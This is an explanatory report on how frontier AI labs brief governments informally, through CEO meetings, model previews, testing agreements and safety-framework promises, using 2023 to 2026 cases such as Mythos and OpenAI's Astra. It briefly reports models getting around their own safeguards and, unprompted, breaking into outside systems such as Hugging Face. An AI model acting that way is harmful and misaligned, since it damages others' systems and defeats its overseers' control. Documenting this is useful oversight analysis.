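# Informal briefings and personal contacts between frontier AI labs and government officials

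## How governments hear from AI companies without a legal duty to report

Governments learn much of what they know about the most advanced AI systems from the companies that build them, through calls, meetings, demonstrations and tests that no law requires. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic confirmed that it had briefed the US administration on Mythos, a new model with an unusual ability to find security flaws in software. At the time, Anthropic was suing the Defense Department for labelling it a supply-chain risk.

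*Anthropic talking to the Trump administration about its next AI model* (Alper, 2026) quoted the company's co-founder Jack Clark as saying that "the government has to know about this stuff", but it was not clear which agencies Anthropic was dealing with. The tense Clark used is also uncertain, since Alper quotes him as saying "we're talking to them about Mythos", while Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) has "we talked to them".

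A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The word "frontier" acquired an official meaning in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary safety promises to the Biden administration (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then meant more powerful than GPT-4 or Claude 2. That threshold moves with every release, and the public cannot look up the current one because the Trump administration's later term, "covered frontier model", depends on a classified benchmark of cyber skills.

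Informal contact is communication between a lab and officials that no law requires and whose form, timing and content the parties choose. It can still be highly organised, with nondisclosure terms and classified rooms. Some laws now require certain reports, chiefly of serious incidents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that California and New York have passed frontier-model laws. The EU's AI Act also puts duties on the makers of the most powerful models.

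### From a phone call to a signed agreement

The least formal contact is a call or meeting between a company's leaders and politicians. Either side can start one, and no one has to keep a record. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris convened the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the companies then requested and got a second meeting, on cybersecurity, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Some meetings are partly ceremonial, like the September 2025 dinner whose guests' tributes appear in the White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025). Others have a specific purpose. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House on 17 April 2026, the administration was seeking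 wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

A capability briefing is a private talk, slide presentation or demonstration in which a lab shows officials what a model can do, using examples the lab picks. Officials also brief companies. In early August 2026, White House staff took companies through the government's new procedure for reviewing models but let nobody scan or photograph the document, and the companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

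In a model preview, government testers can use a model and ask it their own questions before its general release. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. With such a version, testers can see what the model could do for a user who got past its refusals.

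Labs can preview models to the government under a signed testing agreement. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI, under an earlier name, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI added Google, Microsoft, and xAI in May 2026, by which time it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. No law requires a lab to sign, and NIST announced no penalty for a lab that stops cooperating.

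The Trump administration intended its voluntary framework to turn these informal contacts into a regular procedure. Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and a White House official said it was ready by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", give officials access to it, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described a review of up to a month before public release, but the order places the review earlier, up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

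On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House that promises officials little, if any, information. Trump called it "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and for a board-level committee to review the company's internal progress reports. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

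Two more channels depend on particular people. Some AI lab employees hold a security clearance, which lets them see classified information if they also need to know it. They can discuss secret threats with officials or work beside scientists at the government's national laboratories. People also move between government posts and the companies those posts deal with, a pattern known as the revolving door, and bring their knowledge and contacts with them.

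### The bodies on the government side

Most of the US agencies below have a part in this under the June 2026 order.

- The White House sets policy and convenes the chief executives, and its National Cyber Director and science adviser help to shape the reviews.
- The Commerce Department houses NIST and CAISI, which tests frontier models and serves as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.
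- The Treasury leads the creation of a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and code security, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) directs the defence of civilian federal networks and helps operators such as rural hospitals and community banks to get security tools.
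- The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government.
- The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.
- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the member states and EU institutions on cyber threats.

A US lab with something to report can therefore contact more than one agency. CAISI is officially the primary contact, but Trump's order gave the joint lead on the framework to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and gave Commerce only a consulting role. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or his sources, so the claim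 is hard to check, but if he is right, a formally voluntary channel can work much like a licence.

According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear in August 2026 whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the US framework; the EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond.

### The steps a warning must pass

Suppose that a model turns out to be dangerous in some new way. Before a government can do anything about it through informal contact, six things have to happen:

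1. Someone in the lab notices.
2. The lab decides to tell the government.
3. The message reaches an official.
4. The official understands it.
5. The official believes it.
6. The official can act on it.

A failure at any of the six steps stops the warning. If a warning has a 90% chance of passing each step, given that it passed the one before, its chance of passing all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The 90% figure is invented to illustrate how nearly half of warnings can be lost even when each step usually works.

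Some safety warnings at OpenAI seem to have stalled early. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the company's executives brushed aside internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Duball, drawing on the same report, adds that company emails show executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Staff had noticed the danger, and the trouble lay with the people who decide how the company responds. Government officials, however skilled, can't make up for a failure at that point unless an employee goes to them directly.

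In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects internet traffic. The companies say they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government. VandeHei reports that at least three labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and CAISI in private conversations that began in the summer.

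The labs thought they could plausibly break encryption if they used enough computing power, but they had not done so. An official who missed this fairly subtle distinction might have panicked or ignored the warning. The NSA evidently took the message seriously, probably in part because competitors were bringing similar news and the agency's own codebreakers could judge the mathematics.

The administration asked the labs to pause this line of work, according to VandeHei, who could not tell whether all of them did. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their statement. The order in force authorises no compulsory licensing, so a request may have been the most that officials could make quickly. On 2 December the government also publicly warned that organisations should move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers and does not share the weaknesses.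 That advice only works if thousands of organisations follow it, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish moving their systems.

The channels help at different steps. A chief executive's call can reach the president in minutes but may give specialists little they can use. A preview takes longer to arrange, but it helps officials both understand and believe the warning, because the testers see the behaviour for themselves. Neither channel helps if the lab never looked for the danger.

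### Selectivity, reliability and durability

Selectivity, one of three tests that apply to every channel, concerns who is told and what is left out. The August 2026 framework does badly on this test. Axios found that companies without an invitation still did not know its contents, and that the final version included no process for reporting incidents to the public. A channel can be selective for good reason, since attackers can use details of an unpatched flaw, but the people it leaves out may be the ones who have to patch it.

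Reliability is how far officials can believe what a lab tells them. A lab that briefs the government usually wants something from it. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's label in court when Clark spoke in April 2026, so it had a strong reason to look helpful on national security. What it told officials about Mythos may still have been true, but they needed some way to check it.

A channel is durable if it outlasts the people and governments that made it. In 2023 the companies said they intended to keep their voluntary commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Testing has survived a change of president, although the Commerce Department recast the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI (Burkhardt, *NIST Announcements*, 2025) and CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements. Relations that rest on personal standing look more fragile. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes companies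 "navigating personalities and broader politics as much as policy". A company that has learned to work with one set of officials in this way may have to start again with the next.

### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Biden and Harris convene four chief executives | White House |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments | Ee and O’Brien |
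| September 2023 | Eight more companies make commitments | White House |
| August 2024 | US institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | MeriTalk |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Burkhardt |
| 4 September 2025 | Trump hosts technology chiefs at a White House dinner | White House |
| March 2026 | Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Alper |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos | Alper |
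| 13 April 2026 | Clark confirms talks with the administration about Mythos | Alper |
| 17 April 2026 | Amodei attends a White House meeting | Bloomberg Government |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order for a voluntary framework | White House |
| June 2026 | Anthropic and the administration discuss lifting export controls on its latest models | Axios |
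| Summer 2026 | Private talks on AI and encryption begin | VandeHei |
| 4 August 2026 | White House staff present the finished framework to companies | Axios |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Basu |
| 2 December 2026 | US government issues its public warning on cryptography | Anthropic |
| 5 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement | Anthropic |

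## Meetings and calls between chief executives and political leaders

Presidents, prime ministers and senior ministers can order other people to act, so a chief executive who talks to one has direct access to that power. Governments convened most of the publicly known meetings, but private conversations are harder to count. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, had been talking privately about AI with OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei for about a year before Axios reported it in April 2026.

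Aides usually settle the topics in advance, and sometimes the announcements. Afterwards each side may publish a few sentences confirming that the meeting happened and roughly what it was about. Most of what outsiders know about the conversation itself comes from anonymous sources or from participants who talk to reporters.

### Washington and London in May 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Harris met Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House (2023) summary lists ten officials, including Harris. Only one, Arati Prabhakar, ran a science office. The others dealt with commerce, national security, the economy, domestic policy, law and politics. President Biden dropped by and told the executives, according to MeriTalk, "I hope you can educate us as to what you think is most needed". The group discussed openness about AI systems, how to test them, and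 how to protect them from attackers.

The administration had announced several AI measures connected with this meeting before it began, including $140 million for seven new research institutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks*. The meeting therefore cannot have caused those measures, and officials more likely scheduled it to draw attention to them. Deseret News reported that a summary given to journalists in advance promised "a frank conversation", and the White House afterwards described the discussion as "frank and constructive".

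The voluntary promises that seven companies made on 21 July are more likely to have resulted from the May meeting. They came eleven weeks after it and dealt with some of the same subjects, such as testing and security, and the executives had agreed in May to keep talking. It's plausible that the meeting opened the negotiation, but the timing and shared subjects don't prove it. The administration already had a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and a risk management framework, and its staff could have started such talks without a visit from the chief executives.

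In London on 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Chloe Smith, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to their joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as well as voluntary safety measures that the labs were considering. The executives agreed to work with Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce.

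That taskforce later grew into UK AISI, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. Here too, the taskforce already had its £100 million when the executives arrived, and Sunak restated the approach to regulation from an existing policy paper. The meeting may have helped the taskforce win the labs' cooperation, which it needed and could not simply buy. A joint statement is weak evidence of this, since both sides wanted the meeting to look useful.

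### The call before Mythos Preview

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke by phone with a group of technology executives about a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. CNBC first reported the call, citing two anonymous sources. Heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* gives CNBC's list of executives: Amodei, Altman, Pichai, Nadella, Elon Musk of xAI, and the heads of two cybersecurity companies, George Kurtz of CrowdStrike and Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks. Varghese's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* reports that Anthropic declined to comment and five of the other companies did not immediately respond.

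In May, the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* gave a fuller account. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were also on the call. An earlier White House briefing had helped to alarm Vance, who worried that models able to find software flaws on their own could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants through attacks that local governments were not equipped to handle. "We all need to work together on this," he told the executives.

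The two accounts differ slightly in emphasis. CNBC reports that officials mainly asked the executives about the security of their models and how to respond if the models came to favour attackers, while the Journal reports that Vance gave a warning. Both could have happened on the same call. In both accounts, officials had already heard about Mythos, and the call let senior politicians check their concern with several companies at once and ask for help.

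On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of some of the largest US banks at the Treasury at short notice to make sure they were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those called in. Many were in town for another event, which made the meeting easier to arrange, but a technical agency with a worrying test result would still have struggled to assemble them that week.

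The Journal reported that the call "set in motion a chaotic administration response". The White House put Cairncross in charge, officials asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access for the time being, and staff began considering an executive order on oversight of the most advanced models. Trump signed an order in June, but it made the review voluntary.

This is stronger evidence of influence than anything from 2023, because people familiar with the events connected the call to what followed. But it doesn't isolate the call's effect. The briefing that alarmed Vance came earlier, and Mythos was about to become public knowledge anyway, so some response was likely even without the call.

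The response also split the administration. Other officials resented Cairncross's control over it, and some feared an overreaction. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, said of the reaction, "People are treating this like some existential threat." He had earlier accepted that the danger was real, but he argued that companies could handle it by using the same AI tools to strengthen their defences.

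It was also unclear what Anthropic had agreed to. On 10 April Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that Anthropic was holding back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". The company had presented the limited release as its own precaution. Both may be true, but outsiders could not tell from these statements whether the government had asked for the delay or who would decide when it ended.

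### Amodei at the White House

Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on 17 April, while the Pentagon's supply-chain label was still in dispute. Trump had written of Anthropic in February that the administration "will not do business with them again!" A Trump adviser told Axios that the quarrel had been "elevated to Susie" so that she could "hear Dario out, determine what is bullsh-t" and start to find a way forward. Someone familiar with Bessent's thinking said he came to get everyone "on the same page". Before the meeting, both sides had tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with other departments.

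A chief of staff can find out in an hour whether an executive is willing to bargain, but she can't find out whether a model breaks into computer systems as well as its maker claims. The White House seems to have understood this. Before the meeting, an official stressed that any new technology the government might use would need a technical period for evaluation (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*).

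Anthropic afterwards described "a productive discussion" of shared priorities such as cybersecurity, America's lead in AI, and AI safety. The White House called it an "introductory meeting" that was "productive and constructive", and referred to "protocols to address the challenges associated with scaling this technology". Neither statement, as Axios quoted it, mentioned Mythos or announced a decision.

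Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reports that Trump said "I have no idea" when asked about the meeting. He may not have been told, or he may have preferred not to answer. If he didn't know, then word of a meeting between his closest aide and a company he had personally tried to ban from government had not reached him that day.

Twelve days later, Axios reported that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply-chain label and use Anthropic's new models, including Mythos. The meeting probably helped, but agencies were already interested. Before Amodei arrived, two sources had told Axios that a deal on access could come soon. One official said that "every agency except [the Department of] War" wanted to use Anthropic. Wiles and Bessent may mostly have approved what much of the government wanted to do.

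The meeting did not settle how widely Anthropic could share the model. By 1 May the company was responding to a report that the government opposed wider access because Anthropic lacked the computing power. "Compute is not a constraint," its spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Someone with access to the company's capacity figures could have checked this, but a friendly conversation two weeks earlier was not enough to do so.

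Some officials distrusted the improvement in relations between Anthropic and the government. "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," one told Axios, adding that it was working. The complaint was about Anthropic's motives, not about whether Mythos was dangerous.

### The G7 summit at Évian

The French government brought the heads of several AI companies to the June 2026 G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains. The presidential office published a guest list beforehand, and leaders had said they wanted to learn about the technology's opportunities and threats, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026). The main event was a working lunch on 17 June. Its official subject was "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence", according to the G7 Research Group's *Participants* (2026).

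Trump brought Rubio, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met with executives from Meta, Salesforce, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Heads of labs in Japan, Germany, Italy and the UK also came. The group was probably too large for anyone to explain much.

The lunch was closed to the press, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed some of the remarks. Amodei asked the democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter". Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body and said that people would look back on this period as "the foothills of the singularity", meaning the approach of runaway technological change. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He proposed an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis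 of what AI could do.

These are political requests, which a leader can understand without knowing how a model works. None of the reported remarks would have helped anyone judge a particular system. The executives may have made more technical remarks that their aides and the reporters left out, evidently because they thought the politics more worth repeating.

Altman also held separate meetings with many of the heads of state, who told him repeatedly that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. They had a practical reason to ask, since the Trump administration had just put export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and a foreign government could lose access because of a decision in Washington it had no part in. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters after the lunch that common standards could help ensure continued access. He described "a coalescing" around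 the idea of a forum for democratic countries, led by the United States.

Lehane's account shaped the first reports, partly because the other companies did not immediately respond to questions. President Macron publicly urged the wealthy democracies to work together on regulation, and Newsday (2026) described Altman's appeal as similar. That supports Lehane's broad claim, though wanting a forum is not the same as agreeing on who could join it or what powers it would have.

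Trump called the meeting "excellent". "It's going to be the biggest thing ever," he said of AI, adding that it was "both great and could be bad" and that America was leading China. Remarks at a press conference are a poor test of what a politician has understood, but these suggest that the easiest parts of the message to remember were that AI is important, that it needs care, and that there is a race.

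### Chinese leaders and lab founders

Most Chinese meetings on public record are part of the state's ordinary consultations on the economy. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a symposium held by Premier Li Qiang. Li wanted comments on the draft Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of policy. Liang was the only guest from a company building large language models, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The other guests included bankers, robotics experts, a champion gymnast and a deputy director of the National Library.

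Business Recorder reported that the meeting was closed and that Liang was one of nine speakers. In the official account, the participants praise the previous year's economic management and offer suggestions, and Li sets out his plans for growth. The account doesn't include any specific remarks Liang may have made to Li about AI.

Even less is known about Liang's contact with Xi Jinping. On 17 February 2025 Xi held a symposium for private business leaders, at which six executives gave speeches. Liang was in the audience, according to video and media reports cited by Fortune (2025), but was not among the speakers. Analysts saw the event as a symbolic end to the state's crackdown on technology companies. An invitation showed political favour, which matters a great deal to a Chinese company, but it is not evidence that Liang explained his work to Xi.

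Li has continued to invite founders of AI companies to symposiums. Yan Junjie of MiniMax spoke at the one in January 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI followed in April, when Li called for faster use of AI in manufacturing, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Premier Li Qiang urges faster adoption of industrial AI*. According to Trivium China's *Li Qiang invites Moonshot AI to econ symposium* (2026), senior leaders had by then met "pretty much every major" Chinese AI model developer.

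Xi also sees companies on inspection tours. Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025) describes his April 2025 visit to a Shanghai centre housing more than 100 AI businesses. In February 2026 he talked with researchers and heads of technology firms at a Beijing business park, according to Xinhua's *Xi visits IT innovation park in Beijing* (2026).

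China's leaders get technical instruction separately, at regular study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group. The sessions last about two hours, and a lecture by an academic usually takes up most of that time, according to ChinaTalk. The April 2025 session was on AI, and the official summary, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, as the lecturer. The party chooses the lecturers, and they have their own opinions, but none of the US meetings described above is known to have offered two hours with someone who wasn't there to represent a company.

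In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly of "loss of control" over AI, his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, noted that he had raised the danger in January at a study session on future technologies in general. This sequence does not show that a lab founder persuaded him. Arcesati also doubted that Chinese leaders used the phrase in quite the same sense as Western safety researchers.

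Officials below the premier seem to handle the detailed discussions with companies. In mid-2026, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss whether to limit foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. The premier's symposium, with nine speakers covering the whole economy, leaves little time for such specific questions.

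### What a leader can learn, and what goes wrong

In a short conversation, a leader can learn that a danger is new, who might be hurt and how soon, and what decision the visitor wants. Vance, for example, worried about small-town hospitals and water plants. He didn't need to know how Mythos finds flaws to see that a rural water company has few people to fix them. But he would have needed specialists and time to judge how often the model succeeds, whether rival models could do the same, or whether restricting access would allow enough time for repairs.

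The argument for these contacts is that they are fast and involve people with the authority to act. Bessent could summon bankers within days. In June, after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had got past the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models, PBS reported that the president's team "abruptly slapped foreign export restrictions on the company". A report passed up through an agency would probably have taken longer.

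But a leader can act just as quickly on a message that is wrong or exaggerated. A leader's authority also doesn't guarantee that the people below will work together, as the quarrels after the April call showed. Defenders of fast action can answer that some measures are easy to undo. Warning banks to check their systems does little harm if the threat turns out to be smaller than feared. The case for a technical check first is much stronger for restrictions that cut customers off from a product.

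Critics also point out that these conversations convey little technical content. The reply is that a leader mostly needs to know whom to send the problem to. That is true if the leader does send it on, and waits for the answer when it is safe to wait. Britain had such an answer on Mythos by the time Amodei met Wiles, because UK AISI had evaluated the model and found it a "step up" over earlier ones. The arrangement fails when a political aide has to decide for herself which of a company's claims are true, which is roughly the job Trump's adviser described for Wiles.

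Experts did take part in these meetings and calls, so the related complaint that there were too few is overstated in its simplest form. Prabhakar attended in 2023, Cairncross and the heads of two security companies joined the April call, and Hassabis, who spoke at Évian, has a Nobel prize. But most of the people who understood the technology also had something to sell. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the kind of attack that worried Vance. Their chiefs may well have given good advice, but a leader would want at least one person on the call who could contradict them and had no product to sell. Cairncross presumably had that role on the April call, if anyone did.

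The remaining objection is that much depends on who gets access. Group meetings reduce this problem because rivals on the same call can correct each other, though they won't correct a view that suits them all. After seeing Amodei, the White House promised to hold similar talks with other AI companies. The Biden administration could also point to Harris's meeting with consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, described in the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023). But that meeting took place in July 2023, ten weeks after she saw the chief executives and only about a week before the companies announced their promises, so these leaders had little time to get the promises changed.

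## Private briefings and previews of unreleased models

Officials can learn about an unreleased model by hearing the lab describe it, by watching a demonstration, or by testing it themselves.

Officials can receive a description of a model within hours. They learn what the lab claims and can hold the company to it later, but they usually can't judge from the description alone whether the claim is true. Mathematics is a partial exception. If a lab writes out an attack on a cipher, the NSA's codebreakers can work through it without using the model that found it.

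A demonstration shows that the model did something at least once, under conditions the lab chose, but it is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a certain break-in. A lab that runs 50 attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one success, and officials who see only that success will probably overestimate the model. A lab that wants to reassure officials can just as easily show them a failure instead.

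Testers with access to a model choose the tasks, count the failures and look for abilities the lab didn't mention. They still can't prove that an ability is absent. If a model fails all 30 attempts at something dangerous, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to the version they tested, with the tools and time they had.

CAISI's agreements with the labs are the main standing US arrangement for government tests of unreleased models. The agreements of August 2024 gave CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after public release. After testing a model, government evaluators can suggest ways for the lab to improve it. These tests cover models that the lab has offered, but officials may still need someone in the company to tell them if a more dangerous one exists.

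### Written promises to tell the government

A lab's safety framework is its published policy on when a model becomes dangerous and what the company will then do. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed safeguards beyond ASL-2, the company's ordinary level of protection. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a weaker commitment, that the company will "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

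Anthropic decides whether a model needs the extra protection, and Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is material. Neither policy sets a deadline. Labs revise these policies often, so the wording may have changed since.

OpenAI also grades its own models. Astra, which it was close to releasing in early September 2026, was the first to reach its "critical" level for cyber ability. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, this grade requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Such safeguards protect the public whether or not officials know about the model, but they don't give officials any information about it.

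The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar gap. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the model during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into other people's computer systems. If they fail, the reports go to the board committee, and the company can decide whether to pass them on.

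In April, Jack Clark made a simpler promise. Cyber Daily quoted him as saying that Anthropic would "talk to them about the next models as well", referring to the Trump administration, but he didn't say at what stage. A lab could keep every one of these promises and still tell the government late, because its own staff judge when the promise applies.

### Three cases from 2026

The known dates for three disclosures are below. "Unclear" marks a gap.

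| Case | Lab knows | Officials hear | Officials test | Public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Unclear | By about 31 March | UK by 17 April; US unclear | 7 April |
| OpenAI's next models | By May | Meetings planned for 29 and 30 July; earlier contact unclear | By 3 September for Astra | May for a mathematical result; September for Astra |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | Unclear | From the summer | Unclear | 2 December in outline |

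### Mythos Preview

Some officials knew about Mythos by the end of March, since a White House briefing had alarmed Vance before his call with technology executives. It is less clear whether Anthropic gave that briefing.

Anthropic's claims about Mythos were unusually easy to check in one respect, because software makers can confirm flaws in their own products without trusting Anthropic or using the model. Cyber Daily reported that by mid-April Mythos had found "thousands" of major flaws in software, including web browsers and operating systems, and that 99% of them were still unpatched. But confirming the flaws doesn't establish how much human help the model needed to find them, or how easily an attacker could repeat the work.

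Officials needed access for that, and in mid-April many agencies didn't have it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that agencies were asking the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how they operate, whether they could use the model. The office said it was looking into it. CAISI may have had access sooner under its testing agreement. UK AISI had evaluated Mythos by the time Amodei went to the White House on 17 April.

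The agencies wanted to use Mythos as well as evaluate it, because it could help Energy and Treasury officials find weak points in the electric grid and the financial system before attackers did. One official told Axios that the government "has a responsibility to evaluate every model", but also accused Anthropic of "fear tactics". The two views are reasonably compatible, since testing a model is a way to check whether the company is exaggerating.

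According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was preparing by 5 May to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Trump had set out on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints.

### OpenAI's previews and Altman's July visit

In June the government was already asking to see models before release, though it had no settled procedure. OpenAI let the White House preview GPT-5.6's abilities, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 24 June Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Lutnick's own department houses CAISI, so if he had to ask, perhaps no single office was keeping track of the tests and approvals.

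Two days later, OpenAI announced that it was staggering the release at the administration's request and that customers would first need government clearance (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The preview had therefore changed the launch within days, although it had no legal force. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before the release, which may include the staggered rollout.

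Altman's next visit was about a later generation of models. He planned to meet officials including Lutnick and Bessent on 29 and 30 July, and to see members of Congress, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline*.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters on 21 July that part of the briefing would cover how the models would affect work. *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026) gives a fuller agenda, which includes the abilities and safety failures of OpenAI's most powerful model. The model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry and could run coordinated teams of AI agents. It had also repeatedly got around its own safeguards and, without being told to, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin wrote before the meetings, so officials may have heard something different.

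Altman wanted speedy approval, and his timing was good. The administration had to finish its review framework by 1 August, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Two or three days before that deadline, two cabinet members whose departments had a part in the new procedure would hear about a model's dangers from someone asking them to approve it quickly. Altman may have been candid with them, but they would still have wanted their own testers' results before they agreed.

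Lehane gave the recent release of Kimi K3 as another reason for speed. The model, made by the Chinese start-up Moonshot, rivalled the best American ones. He said the US needed a process for getting its leading models to cybersecurity specialists, including those in allied countries.

It is hard to say how much of this was news to officials. OpenAI had published the geometry result in May, so its staff had known for at least two months that the model could do original mathematics, and officials could have read about it. The Hugging Face break-in was also public by 26 July, but it is unclear when OpenAI first told the government about it. A month later, OpenAI admitted in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

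In an Axios interview at the start of September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. He noted that the process was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it." Astra was probably among the models he went to Washington to discuss, though the main evidence is the timing.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

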